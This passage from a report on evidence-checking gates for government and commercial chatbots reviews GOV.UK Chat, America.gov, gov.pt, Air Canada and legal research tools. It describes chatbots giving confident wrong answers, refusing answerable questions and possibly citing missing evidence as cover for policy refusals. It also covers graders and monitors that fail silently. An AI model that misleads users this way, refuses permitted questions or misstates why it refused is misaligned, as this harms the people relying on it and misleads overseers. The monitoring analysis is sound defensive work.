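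The speed results are encouraging. Supervisor approval and adviser confidence are weaker evidence of quality, because a busy supervisor can approve a wrong answer and an adviser can be confident in one. Still, supervisors can catch errors that a support check can't. For example, they may know that a rule changed last week and the web page is out of date.

The main drawback is the supervisors' time. Some advisers in the pilot wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves instead of waiting, and Citizens Advice began to explore this for experienced staff. If each review took two minutes, a council with 10,000 questions a day would need 333 hours of staff time a day to review every answer, compared with 130 for handing over half of the refusals. Reviewing every answer makes more sense for a service that already has an adviser in every conversation, or for the few categories in which the council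 can't tolerate a wrong answer.

The pilot also supports asking clarifying questions. Vague or incomplete questions led to worse drafts, and the team planned to have Caddy ask follow-up questions. In a council's assistant, follow-up questions could prevent some failed checks, so that fewer reach staff.

### Reusing the expert's answer

Once the travel team has found the hours, the next user who asks for them shouldn't have to wait. Citizens Advice planned a bank of vetted answers that advisers could use without a supervisor's review and that might later support a chatbot for the public.

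Shahid and colleagues describe how such a bank could grow. In their example, an employee asks whether parental leave covers adoption, which the company's policy doesn't specify. The assistant sends the personnel team a question with three possible answers: yes, no, or decide case by case. If nobody replies by 5 p.m., the default is to decide case by case. Someone chooses "yes" within 30 seconds, the software stores the answer, and the assistant uses it the next time the question comes up. The protocol is still a draft, and the example is only an illustration. Nobody has measured whether the stored answers would be right or how much time they would save.

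The example also shows how the idea could go wrong. The sample code files the stored answer under a section of the parental-leave policy, although the assistant asked only because the policy did not cover the question. A later user who followed the citation would not find the rule there. A 30-second choice about one employee would also become a rule for everyone, perhaps without approval from anyone responsible for the policy.

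Stored answers also go out of date. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the software must update that result whenever the underlying permission changes. Stored answers need the same updating. If the council brings in a 9:30 limit next April, an answer stored this year will be wrong, but a grader that accepts the bank as a source will still approve it.

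The council should put answers about general rules on its website instead of in a separate answer bank. The travel team tells the editor the hours, and the editor adds them to the page about the disabled person's pass, with a named owner and a review date. The assistant can then find the sentence in its next search, its draft can pass the normal check, and people who never use the assistant can read the answer too. Answers that depend on one person's circumstances should stay in that person's case file.

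## What public deployments have reported

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, has an unusually full public record. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which built it, has described the design, published results from two pilots and released some of the code. Most of what is known about other deployments comes from single incidents or small tests. These show what a wrong answer or a refusal can lead to, but rarely how the assistant checked its evidence.

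### How GOV.UK Chat handles a question

GDS built the first prototype in July 2023 and has since replaced most of it. The version described in the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and in the official transparency record, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat* (DSIT is the technology department that GDS belongs to), works roughly like this:

1. Software looks for text shaped like a phone number, email address or card number, and rejects the question if it finds any.
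2. A model checks whether the user is trying to trick the assistant into misbehaving, which engineers call a jailbreak.
3. A model acting as a router decides what kind of message it is, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that published guidance could answer, and picks a response strategy from a fixed set.
4. For a question about guidance, a vector search finds passages. The software then reorders them, giving more weight to types of document that are current and authoritative.
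5. One of Anthropic's Claude models writes an answer from those passages, under instructions to use only GOV.UK guidance and to cite the pages it used.
6. Another call to a model checks the answer against a list of rules before the user sees it.

The assistant searches only part of GOV.UK. When DSIT published the record in October 2025, the collection held about 100,000 of the site's roughly 700,000 pages, split into about 700,000 passages. It leaves out documents likely to contain personal data. It also leaves out the tax authority's detailed internal manuals, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The assistant cannot read other government websites, so its search would probably not find the hours of one council's bus pass, which the council publishes on its own site.

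When the guidance covers only part of a question, the assistant can give a partial answer and point to the nearest relevant page. GDS's stated policy is that a partial reply that states its limits, or no reply, is better than misleading information. This is close to the rule recommended earlier for the bus-pass draft. It works only if the system detects when the guidance doesn't cover the question, and the public documents don't fully explain how it does that.

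### Does the live check grade support?

GDS lists groundedness first among its six evaluation criteria and defines it to mean that responses must follow the retrieved GOV.UK content. DSIT confirms that models graded groundedness during testing. It is not publicly known whether a model also grades each live answer for groundedness and withholds those that score poorly.

According to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a developer page last updated in April 2026, the model that runs the live check returns "False" if the answer is fine, or "True" with the numbers of the rules that the answer broke. The page lists personal information, advice on anything illegal, and political rhetoric as examples of what the rules cover. The full list is in a private repository. The transparency record describes the same step as a filter for advice, language, tone and quality. "Quality"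 might include whether the sources support the answer, or it might mean only that the answer reads well.

The check's origins suggest that its main purpose was not to test whether sources support an answer. The Government Digital Service (GDS) added it in July 2024, after testers who were trying to provoke bad behaviour found problems that the team didn't think better prompts could fix. *Output guardrails* (GDS, 2024) records that the team considered a separate model call for each rule but chose a single call for all of them because it was faster and cheaper, while accepting that a complicated prompt might be less reliable. The team also planned to watch for false positives, which would be needless refusals of good answers. The rules may have changed considerably since then.

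Some of the published code does score answers against their sources, though for evaluation rather than as a gate. In January 2026 GDS merged a change by a developer, chaecramb (2025), in *Add faithfulness metric*, that works in three steps. One model call extracts facts from the sources, another extracts claims from the answer, and a third gives each claim a verdict of "yes", "no" or "idk" (I don't know). The score is the share of claims that did *not* get a "no":

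score = 1 − (claims that the sources contradict) / (all claims)

This metric tests for contradiction, which is much weaker than testing for support. No passage contradicts "at any time" in the bus-pass draft, so that claim should get "idk", and the draft would score a perfect 1.0. In terms of the fact-checking labels described earlier, the metric treats "insufficient" as "supported". The developer was following DeepEval, an open-source evaluation toolkit, so other operators may well be using the same formula without having thought about it.

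In the first trial runs, the evaluator gave a score of 1.0 to an answer it had no sources to check. The assistant had been asked how to apply for a UK passport, and the evaluator extracted ten claims from its answer. The evaluator marked every claim "idk", explaining that there was nothing to check them against, yet the written reason for the score was that the answer "fully aligns with the retrieval context". After the merge, a colleague found that the task looked for the sources in a database where it had never saved them, so it always found none. An empty list of claims causes a similar problem, because it satisfies any rule about every claim.

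This fault shouldn't count too heavily against GOV.UK Chat. The code ran on demand for a single question, nothing published links it to the accuracy figures below, and a colleague found the fault within days because GDS engineers review each other's work in the open. Most operators' graders don't get that scrutiny. A sensible precaution for operators is to give any new grader an answer with its sources removed and confirm that the score falls.

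### What the pilots found

GDS ran two public pilots. For the first, in 2024, it recruited 10,136 people, who asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the GOV.UK app. The main results appear in the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026):

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, earliest benchmark | 76% |
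| Accuracy, latest figure, all topics | 90% |
| In-scope questions answered | 88% |
| Average wait for an answer | 10.7 seconds |
| Jailbreak attempts blocked | 508 of 508 |
| App users who found it useful | 73% |
| App users who were satisfied | 64% |

Subject experts and automated tools assess the answers, and an answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content. GDS says that inaccurate answers often address only some parts of the question. It attributes the rise in accuracy from 76% to 90% to its data scientists and to better underlying models. It does not say how much each contributed or whether both figures come from the same set of questions.

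The two satisfaction figures, 73% and 64%, are much less certain than the rest. They appear to come from the app study's 45 survey responses, since 33 and 29 out of 45 round to those percentages. With so few responses, the true figures could easily be more than ten points higher or lower.

If the accuracy and answer rates can be combined, they imply that out of 100 in-scope questions:

- 79 get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90)
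- 9 get an inaccurate one (0.88 × 0.10)
- 12 get no answer.

It may not be valid to combine the 88% answer rate with the accuracy figure, because GDS doesn't say whether experts judged accuracy on the same questions or on a separate test set. It also doesn't say whether a clarifying question or a partial answer counts as an answer. If partial answers count, the same reply could raise the answer rate and lower the accuracy.

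The answer rate also depends on which questions count as in scope. In the app pilot, GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions, about half of the 2,670 that users asked. The others may have been out of scope, or GDS may have reviewed only a sample. If they were all out of scope and went unanswered, the assistant answered about 44% of all questions. Users don't know where the scope ends, so the share of all questions answered matters more to them than the share of in-scope questions answered.

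We can roughly estimate the effect of adding a support gate by using the invented council's gate, which stops 90% of unsupported drafts and 10% of supported ones. Suppose half of the nine inaccurate answers contain unsupported claims, and the other half are incomplete but fully supported. The gate would stop about four of the nine. It would also withhold about eight of the 79 accurate answers. Together, these would double the number of unanswered questions from 12 to 24. By the cost rule, the gate is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than about three times as bad as a refusal. That is surely true for a question about a visa deadline, but it may not be for many everyday questions.

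The estimate depends heavily on the assumed split between false and incomplete answers, which GDS could settle by publishing the number of each. If nearly all the inaccurate answers were incomplete, a support gate would barely improve accuracy, and GDS would do better to work on completeness. GDS may also already have such a gate, in which case the 88% and 90% figures already include its effect.

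### Clarifying questions, waiting and hand-offs

During the pilots, GDS noticed that some people using the web version got no answer because the assistant couldn't confidently answer the question as they had phrased it. The assistant now asks a clarifying question when the original is ambiguous. GDS reports the 88% answer rate straight after describing this change but gives no earlier rate, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

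Other users wanted to talk to an adviser who could see their personal records. The assistant can't transfer them, so for now it offers a referral at best, and a refused user has to find the right helpline and start again. At launch, the Government Digital Service was still planning to explore how to help people who need to contact a department directly. It describes same-screen hand-offs to departments' customer support as longer-term work.

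The average wait of 10.7 seconds is long for a chat, and satisfaction rose when GDS simulated faster replies in a test with 144 people. One option, which users liked, is to show the answer as the model writes it. GDS notes that this would require redesigning some of the safety checks, presumably because the current check can only run on a complete answer.

### Tests since the launch

GOV.UK Chat became available to app users without publicity on March 26, 2026, and the government launched it officially on May 14. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports the same level of performance as in the recent pilot but gives no new percentages. If all 15,000 questions were in scope and the pilot's rates held, about 1,300 would have received inaccurate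 answers and about 1,800 would have received no answer.

Independent tests are small, and most are about tax. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which explains tax to people who can't afford an adviser, asked the assistant a series of common questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes one reply as comprehensive and useful, one as wrong and one as potentially misleading. The consumer organisation Which? tried questions that its readers often ask. According to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026), The Times reported further mistakes found by the tax expert Dan Neidle. A consultancy's essay, Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*, gives a fuller, second-hand account of one of those exchanges.

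None of these testers saw which passages the search had returned, so the last column of the table is a judgement about what a support check would probably have done.

| Question | Reply | Problem | Would a support check stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is capital gains tax due if I give a house to my sister? (LITRG) | No tax arises | The law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due | Probably, unless a passage exempts such gifts |
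| My pension is £33,000. Must I give back my heating payment? (LITRG) | "No", with a later suggestion to check total income | The £35,000 limit applies to total income, not just the pension | Only if the grader notices the hidden assumption |
| My income rises by £1,000 from £99,000. Do I keep tax-free childcare? (Public Sector Network) | Yes, because no upper limit affects you at that level | Eligibility ends when adjusted net income goes over £100,000, and the reply left this out | Probably, if the search found the limit |
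| A basic question about tax on rental income (Which?) | Correct thresholds and deadline | Left out the choice between the £1,000 allowance and actual expenses, among other things | No, because everything in it was right |

The heating payment reply is the most instructive of the four. Like the bus-pass draft, it turns a conditional rule into a flat answer, and it puts that answer first. LITRG worries that people will read the first line and stop. A grader that split the reply into claims might well approve it, because the later sentence about total income is correct. An operator could instead instruct the model to put any condition before the answer ("If your total income is £35,000 or less, you keep the payment"), which doesn't depend on a grader. Asking the user about other income would also work.

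LITRG concluded that accuracy on tax seemed lower than 90%, but acknowledged that its sample was much smaller. Lower accuracy on tax is compatible with 90% accuracy overall. If a fifth of all questions were about tax and the assistant got 70% of those right, it would need to get 95% of the rest right to average 90%. The average is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on any one topic, and tax is among the topics people ask about most.

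Which? also ran into refusals. When its writer asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate, the assistant said it couldn't give advice or couldn't answer. On the third attempt, it said instead that the response hadn't met the content guidelines, because the response might be "unclear or misleading" or might amount to professional advice. Rephrasing the question didn't help.

The third message suggests that the assistant had written a draft and the output check had blocked it, but the reason is unclear. "Misleading" could mean that the guidance didn't support the draft, which would be a refusal in the sense used here. "Professional advice" would mean that policy prohibited the answer regardless of the evidence. The user needs to know which reason applied, because a more specific question might succeed in the first case, while in the second the only useful step is to find an adviser.

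Users bear most of the cost of a wrong answer. According to Which?, people who act on one still owe the tax and perhaps a penalty. The tax authority may have to honour its own incorrect advice, but only where the taxpayer had good reason to trust it and applying the law anyway would be an abuse of power. Which? thinks a taxpayer is unlikely to win this argument because the app repeatedly tells people to check the linked guidance. The warnings therefore protect the government more than the user, which is a reason to give wrong answers about tax more weight when setting a threshold.

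### America.gov: refusing when the evidence exists

On September 29, 2026, the US government launched its own assistant on America.gov. On the first day, someone asked whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election. The assistant replied that official federal assessments had found no fraud on a scale that changed the outcome, which contradicts President Trump. A day later, it answered the same question by saying it did not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections. Agence France-Presse could not establish whether the administration had changed the assistant's settings (*US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*, The Straits Times, 2026). The White House said only that it would continue to update the site.

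Missing evidence probably doesn't explain the refusal. The federal assessments still existed on September 30, and the assistant had used them the day before. Someone may have removed the documents from the collection, or the search may have missed them, but the refusal mentions the subject, not a gap in the sources. That same day, the assistant also continued to contradict the president about inflation, citing official price data, so the change seems to have applied only to elections or to something narrower.

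A rule against discussing elections and a gate that finds no supporting passage can produce almost identical refusals, so an operator or outside observer who counted them together would learn very little from the total. Either refusal could be defensible, since many governments would prefer an official assistant to stay out of election disputes. But citing missing evidence is a factual claim about the sources, and it would be dishonest to use that wording for a decision made on other grounds. The published reports don't show whether America.gov checks its drafts for support.

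### Portugal: a check on the topic

Portugal's public-services portal, gov.pt, has had a retrieval-augmented assistant since January 2025. It covers more than 2,300 services and runs on a large technology company's model. In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026), Branco, Gomes and colleagues used 292 questions to compare the portal's assistant with their own system, which runs on local computers.

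The university system checks the question before drafting an answer, but this check does not cover the draft itself. The software finds up to ten page or section titles close to the question, and the model determines whether the question fits any of them. If not, the assistant replies that the question is outside its field and suggests rephrasing it.

It needlessly refused about 15 of roughly 250 in-scope questions (6%) and let through about six of the 42 it should have turned away. Some of the 42 were obviously off topic, such as a request for a cod recipe. Others sounded like questions about public services but had no answer on the site, such as how to claim back the cost of a Tarot consultation. A topic check is weakest on the second kind, because the title of a page about medical reimbursements fits the Tarot question quite well. A check on the draft answer would have a better chance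 of catching it, since no passage mentions Tarot.

The comparison is less informative about the official assistant. Across in-scope and out-of-scope questions, it scored 4.02 out of 5 when questions were worded directly and 4.01 when they were wordier, against 4.14 and 3.97 for the university system. A judge model gave these scores by comparing each answer with a reference answer. A needless refusal and a confident falsehood can both score zero, so the averages don't show which of the two the gov.pt assistant produces. Branco and colleagues read their own system's failures to distinguish them, but didn't report the same analysis for the official assistant.

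### What wrong answers have cost elsewhere

The best-known legal ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The reply linked to a page that contradicted it. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read that page, and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

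The tribunal's reasoning about the linked page is the important part for an operator. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a company's website was accurate and another was not. A link to the source therefore didn't excuse the wrong answer, whereas in British tax cases the link and the warnings probably would. The ruling binds nobody outside that dispute, and the sum was small. It also establishes nothing about evidence checks, because Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. Even a simple entailment model should have detected the contradiction if the airline had used one to compare the reply with the linked page.

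The mistakes made by New York City's MyCity chatbot were more serious because it advised businesses on their legal duties. Reporters at The Markup found in March 2024 that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and told landlords they could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city. The chatbot stayed online with stronger warnings, and in January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down. The reporting doesn't establish whether the city's pages lacked the right rules, the search failed to retrieve them or the model didn't use them, so outsiders can't tell whether a support check would have helped.

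The Alaska court system had similar trouble before its assistant reached the public. The assistant was meant to answer questions about probate (settling a dead person's estate) using only the courts' own material. In testing, according to an NBC News report from January 2026, it suggested that people looking for legal help try the alumni network of a law school in Alaska. Alaska has no law school, so no court document could have supported the suggestion. A check on the draft is meant to catch this kind of claim. The error also shows how far a model can stray from an instruction to use only the supplied sources. The courts spent more than a year on a project planned for about three months, but that delay is far less harmful than misdirecting a grieving family.

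Those three cases are about false answers. In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale also measured refusals and missing citations when they put more than 200 questions to commercial legal research tools. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if the tool refused or left its key points without a citation. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, although their makers had advertised them as largely free of hallucinations.

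Two of the tools, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated at almost the same rate, about 17%. Lexis+ AI gave incomplete answers to 18% of the questions and accurate ones to 65%, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. Excluding incomplete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with over two-fifths of Ask Practical Law AI's. So the tool that gave incomplete answers far more often was also less reliable when it did answer fully. It seems to have given them largely on questions that it could have got right or that its smaller collection didn't cover. The companies have since changed their products, and they didn't disclose whether a grader was checking the drafts.

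## What refusal rates reveal about a running system

The researchers who compared the legal research tools had to mark every answer to find out how often each tool was wrong. A council that gets thousands of questions a day can't do that, but its software can count refusals as they happen, so the refusal rate is often the first figure to change when something breaks.

Wrong answers come to light slowly, if at all. *SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes an assistant for maintenance staff on a Bosch production line. By April 2026 the assistant had given 10,664 answers. Users flagged 529, and experts confirmed that 400 of those were wrong. That is 3.75% of all answers, but nobody checked the unflagged ones, so the true error rate could be much higher. A council would probably hear about an even smaller share of its mistakes, because someone who wrongly believes they must wait until 9:30 has no reason to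 complain. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, cites earlier work which found that correct labels for live systems are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

An operator can count a gate's refusals exactly if the gate inserts fixed text, but some of the drafts the gate releases are also refusals, written by the model. Thakur and colleagues found that, after one search, two of the 14 model families they tested denied that the thing they were asked about existed more often than they answered "I don't know", while the others mostly answered "I don't know". If the operator counts the gate's and the model's refusals together, the rate could jump or drop after a change of model just because the new model gives one of these answers more often than the old one did. It is better to record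 the gate's refusals, the model's own refusals, policy refusals and technical failures separately.

### What can move the rate

| Cause | Usual effect on the rate | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of question | Rises if the pages don't cover them | Whether the refusals are about one subject |
| Deleted or changed pages | Rises for one topic | The website's publishing log |
| Broken search index | Rises for most topics at once | How many passages each search returns |
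| New version of the model that writes drafts | Rises or falls | Test questions, run on both versions |
| Stricter grader | Rises | Scores for a batch of old drafts, graded again |
| Grader outage | Jumps if the gate fails closed, falls if it fails open | The log of failed checks |

The operator will know about some of these changes in advance, but a supplier can alter a rented model without changing its name. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes in 189 models offered online by ten providers. They sent each model the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities it gave to possible first words of a reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers used a statistical test to check whether the averages had shifted by more than chance would explain. They found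 37 likely changes, affecting 29 of the models.

Hourly checks of this kind would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. But only 23% of the models the group could reach through one large marketplace provide the probabilities. The test also can't distinguish a new model from new software or hardware, and a detected change may have no effect on refusals.

The grader may also be a rented model. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitoring system for search and recommendations that stores a record after every run to guard against silent changes. The record includes the grading model's identity, the mean and median scores, and the share of items that scored low enough to raise an alert. Software compares these figures with baselines from two earlier periods. A council could store the same figures for its gate each day. The mean score is worth keeping because it can drift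 for weeks before many drafts cross the threshold.

### Why the rate doesn't identify the cause

The refusal rate combines three quantities. If *u* is the share of drafts that lack support, *d* is the share of those that the gate stops, and *f* is the share of supported drafts that it wrongly blocks, then

refusal rate = *ud* + (1 − *u*)*f*.

The council's gate refuses 26% of questions because *u* is 20%, *d* is 90% and *f* is 10%. Changing any one of these changes the rate, but changes in two can cancel out. The table shows four situations, each with 1,000 questions.

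| Situation | Refusal rate | Needless refusals | Unsupported answers among those released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 26% | 80 | 20 of 740 (2.7%) |
| Unsupported drafts rise from 20% to 30% | 34% | 70 | 30 of 660 (4.5%) |
| Grader blocks 20% of supported drafts instead of 10% | 34% | 160 | 20 of 660 (3.0%) |
| Unsupported drafts rise to 30%, and the grader stops only 63% of them | 26% | 70 | 110 of 740 (14.9%) |

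The two situations with a 34% rate need different repairs. If more drafts lack support, perhaps because someone deleted a set of pages, the gate is working correctly and the council should restore the pages. If the grader has become stricter, the pages are fine and the council should reset the threshold. Lowering the threshold after losing pages would release more unsupported answers.

The last row is the most worrying. More than five times as many unsupported answers are reaching users, but the refusal rate hasn't changed, so a chart of refusals wouldn't show the problem.

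### When the rate falls

Suppose the refusal rate halves to 13%. The council may have filled the gaps in its website, so that fewer than 4% of drafts now lack support and only about 0.4% of the released answers are unsupported. But the rate would also fall to 13% if the grader had stopped working for half of the questions and the gate had let those drafts through. Then 110 of the 870 released answers, or 12.6%, would be unsupported.

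If the evidence check stops running and answers still go out, refusals fall, which operators can easily mistake for good news. When Microsoft's content filters are down, for example, requests still complete, so an operator who counted only blocked replies would see the number fall. A simple safeguard is to count verdicts as well as refusals. Every released answer should have a "supported" verdict in the log, and any answer without one is a fault, whatever the refusal rate.

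Tools that measure refusals can also fail silently. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) report that a trial run for their test of commercial assistants showed that their refusal classifier had stopped working without an error message. Its fallback would have marked every refusal as a wrong answer. They fixed the fault before the main test.

It is hard to know how common such silent failures are. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) reviewed 36 AI incidents from court documents, regulators' filings and other public sources, and judged that 53% had raised no alert at the time. This percentage is weak evidence about ordinary systems, because incidents that nobody noticed until they did harm are probably more likely to reach a court or a newspaper.

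### A simple alarm

The rate varies from day to day by chance, so the council needs to know how large a change is worth investigating. Factories have long used a chart for this purpose, called a p chart. According to the University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart*, its limits are

*p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the usual rate and *n* is the number of questions. The square root is the standard error, a measure of how much the rate varies by chance. With a usual rate of 26% and 1,000 questions a day, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so the limits are about 22% and 30%. A rate of 34% is well outside them. So is 13%, and the lower limit deserves the same attention as the upper one.

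If the refusal rate varied only by chance, there would be about one false alarm a year. But the mix of questions also changes. A news story can bring the same question dozens of times in a morning, and people may ask about different things at weekends. The council should therefore look at a few months of past rates and widen the limits if ordinary days often fall outside them. At 10,000 questions a day, the formula gives limits of about 25% and 27%, and normal changes in what people ask would probably push the rate outside them every week.

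The chart is slow to detect small, lasting changes. If the true rate rose from 26% to 28%, the daily rate would cross the upper limit only about once every 16 days. A cumulative-sum chart would detect the change sooner. Each day, the software adds that day's rate minus 27% to a running total, which it resets to zero if the total becomes negative. With the alarm set at seven percentage points, the chart would take roughly eight days on average to detect the rise to 28%.

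*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes a similar chart for medical systems, but uses it to track how often clinicians disagree with an automated judge on randomly chosen cases. Disagreement may rise because the judge, the system it grades or the mix of patients has changed, so the paper recommends reviewing all three after an alarm. It also warns that switching off a suspect judge can remove a safeguard, so the operator should test the fallback first. A council whose grader seems too strict should likewise keep the gate on while it investigates.

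### Splitting the rate

An overall refusal rate can hide a failure in one topic. Suppose 50 of the council's 1,000 daily questions are about bus passes, and someone deletes the main page about them. If the refusal rate for that topic rises from 26% to 90%, the overall rate rises only to about 29%, which is within the alarm limits. Counting refusals by topic would make the problem obvious, because the assistant would be refusing 45 of the 50 bus pass questions.

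*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for judging deployed systems, argues that limits on failures should hold for each affected group, not just on average, partly because language models perform worse in some languages. For example, 30 of the council's daily questions might be in Polish. If an update made the grader reject every Polish draft, the overall refusal rate would rise by only about two percentage points, but Polish speakers would lose the service entirely.

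Splitting the refusal rate by reason helps narrow down the cause. A jump in "the pages don't give the answer" suggests missing pages or a faulty search, while a jump in "the pages disagree" suggests that an editor has updated one page and forgotten another. If "the check isn't working" rises, the fault is technical. These labels come from the grader and the software around it, so a faulty grader will also give wrong reasons.

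Smaller groups need to be measured over longer periods. With 50 questions a day, the alarm limits for bus passes are about 7% and 45%, and only a severe fault would push the refusal rate outside them. Over a week, the limits narrow to 19% and 33%. Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. With 20 topics checked daily, chance alone would cause about 20 false alarms a year, so weekly checks are more practical for most topics.

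### Test questions with known outcomes

A refusal rate can change because users ask different questions or because the system has changed. Repeating a fixed set of test questions rules out the first cause. The set should include some questions with answers on the council's website and some without. If the assistant starts refusing the first kind or answering the second, the system or the pages have changed.

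The test by Do Rosario and colleagues shows why both kinds are necessary. They gave three commercial assistants the same 1,000 documents and asked 1,000 factual questions three times each. The documents didn't contain the answers to 18 of the questions.

| Assistant | Refusal rate | Accuracy when it answered | Unanswerable questions it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% |
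| OpenAI | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% |

A perfect assistant would have refused 1.8% of the questions. Gemini refused 0.2%, only 1.6 percentage points fewer, even though it answered 53 of the 54 attempts at unanswerable questions. Most of those answers were correct because the model could supply the facts without the documents, which it could not do for one council's rules. CustomGPT.ai refused the most unanswerable questions, but nearly all the questions it refused were answerable from the documents.

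CustomGPT.ai ran this test itself. With only 18 unanswerable questions, the test is too small to separate the two lower figures in the last column. The OpenAI and Gemini assistants were also instructed to decline when the documents lacked the answer, but the CustomGPT.ai assistant was not. Even so, the gap between Gemini and the others is too large to be chance, and accuracy alone would not have shown it.

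The council should run its test questions every day and after every update. Abbas and colleagues suggest measuring the share of questions whose outcome changes between two versions:

*D* = Pr[*g*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) ≠ *g*<sub>new</sub>(*x*)],

where *g*(*x*) is what the system does with question *x*, such as answering, refusing or handing over. Suppose an update makes the assistant refuse ten of 200 test questions that it used to answer, and answer ten that it used to refuse. The refusal rate stays the same, but *D* is 10%, and staff have 20 questions to look at. The measure misses a reply that changes from right to wrong, so somebody still has to mark the answers.

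Grouping tests by risk can expose faults that an average hides. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual study of coding tasks, found that models stayed reliable across updates on some kinds of task but failed on others. One model's code passed every test on the first day and failed a security test the next day. The paper suggests that the supplier may have changed the model without notice, though a single failure could also be due to variation between runs.

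Test questions need updating when the sources change. If the council publishes the hours of the disabled person's pass, the assistant should answer a question that it previously should have refused. The software should also leave test questions out of the public refusal rate, since a few hundred a day would distort it.

### Reviewing refused and released answers

Test questions show whether the system has changed, but staff need to read real cases to find out how often it fails the people who use it. A council might pick 100 refused drafts and 100 released answers at random each week, which would take ten hours to review at three minutes each.

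Reviewing refused drafts is the quickest way to separate the two causes of a 34% refusal rate. In a sample of 100 refusals, about 21 will be needless if more drafts lack support and about 47 if the grader has become stricter, a difference easily large enough to detect. Released answers are much less useful for separating the causes, because reliably distinguishing a rate of 4.5% from one of 3.0% would take more than 1,000 reviews. Reviewing them is still essential because they are the only direct evidence of what users are being told, and a sample of 100 would usually reveal a rate as bad as 14.9%.

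The sample has to be random. Complaints and thumbs-down clicks help find individual mistakes, but a participant in a NIST workshop warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, and a user who received a convincing wrong answer may be happy with it. Reviewers should also judge each draft before they see the grader's verdict, so that it doesn't influence them.

If a refusal was needless, the grader needs fixing. For the rest, the reviewer has to find out why the evidence was missing by searching the website for a page that the assistant didn't find. This is slow, but software can do part of it.

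### AskALCF: tracing failures to their causes

The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, a US government laboratory's supercomputing centre, has an assistant that answers users' questions from its documentation. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) presents software that reads the assistant's logs and assigns each failure to the team that could fix it. The software runs after the user has received the answer, so it can diagnose a failure but cannot block the answer.

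The software checks whether the passages the assistant retrieved contained enough information to answer the question, and whether the whole collection did.

| Retrieved passages sufficient? | Whole collection sufficient? | Where the fault lies | Bus-pass example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The search | A page gives the hours, but the search missed it |
| No | No | The documentation | No page gives the hours |
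| Yes | Yes | The model or its instructions, if the answer is bad | The search found the hours, but the draft gets them wrong |

A council that applied these tests to refused drafts could add grader error to the last row as another possibility, for cases where the passages were sufficient and the draft was right.

No model can read an entire collection for every question, so the second test uses a wider search. The software rewrites the question in several ways, combines vector and keyword searches, lists the facts a full answer needs, and checks whether the results contain each essential one. If an essential fact is missing from the results, that is strong evidence, but not proof, that the collection has no page containing it. Neither test uses the assistant's answer, because a bad answer could make good passages look inadequate.

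The software checks for outages and broken tools first, so that it doesn't attribute a failure to the model when a service was down. It then applies the two sufficiency tests, and assesses the quality of the answer only if the retrieved passages were sufficient. If it assessed every answer, it would attribute many failures to the model that began with the search.

A separate detector sorts replies into full refusals, partial refusals and ordinary answers. It first removes code, references and clarifying questions, then counts the remaining claims. Full refusals skip the tests of answer quality because they contain no claims to check. Partial refusals are still tested, and the detector treats doubtful cases as partial so that hedged guesses are tested too.

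Jiang and colleagues ran the software on 2,174 replies from 1,229 conversations. An early version could not assign a cause, or confirm that nothing was wrong, for 900 of them (41.4%). After improvements, this fell to 309 (14.2%). Both versions graded the same replies, so the drop came from changes to the software, not the assistant. Most of the gain came from 684 replies that the early version left unexplained because its retrieval test had returned no verdict. Once the test worked, 198 replies from the wider group without verdicts turned out to be healthy, so the 41.4% had included some replies with nothing wrong.

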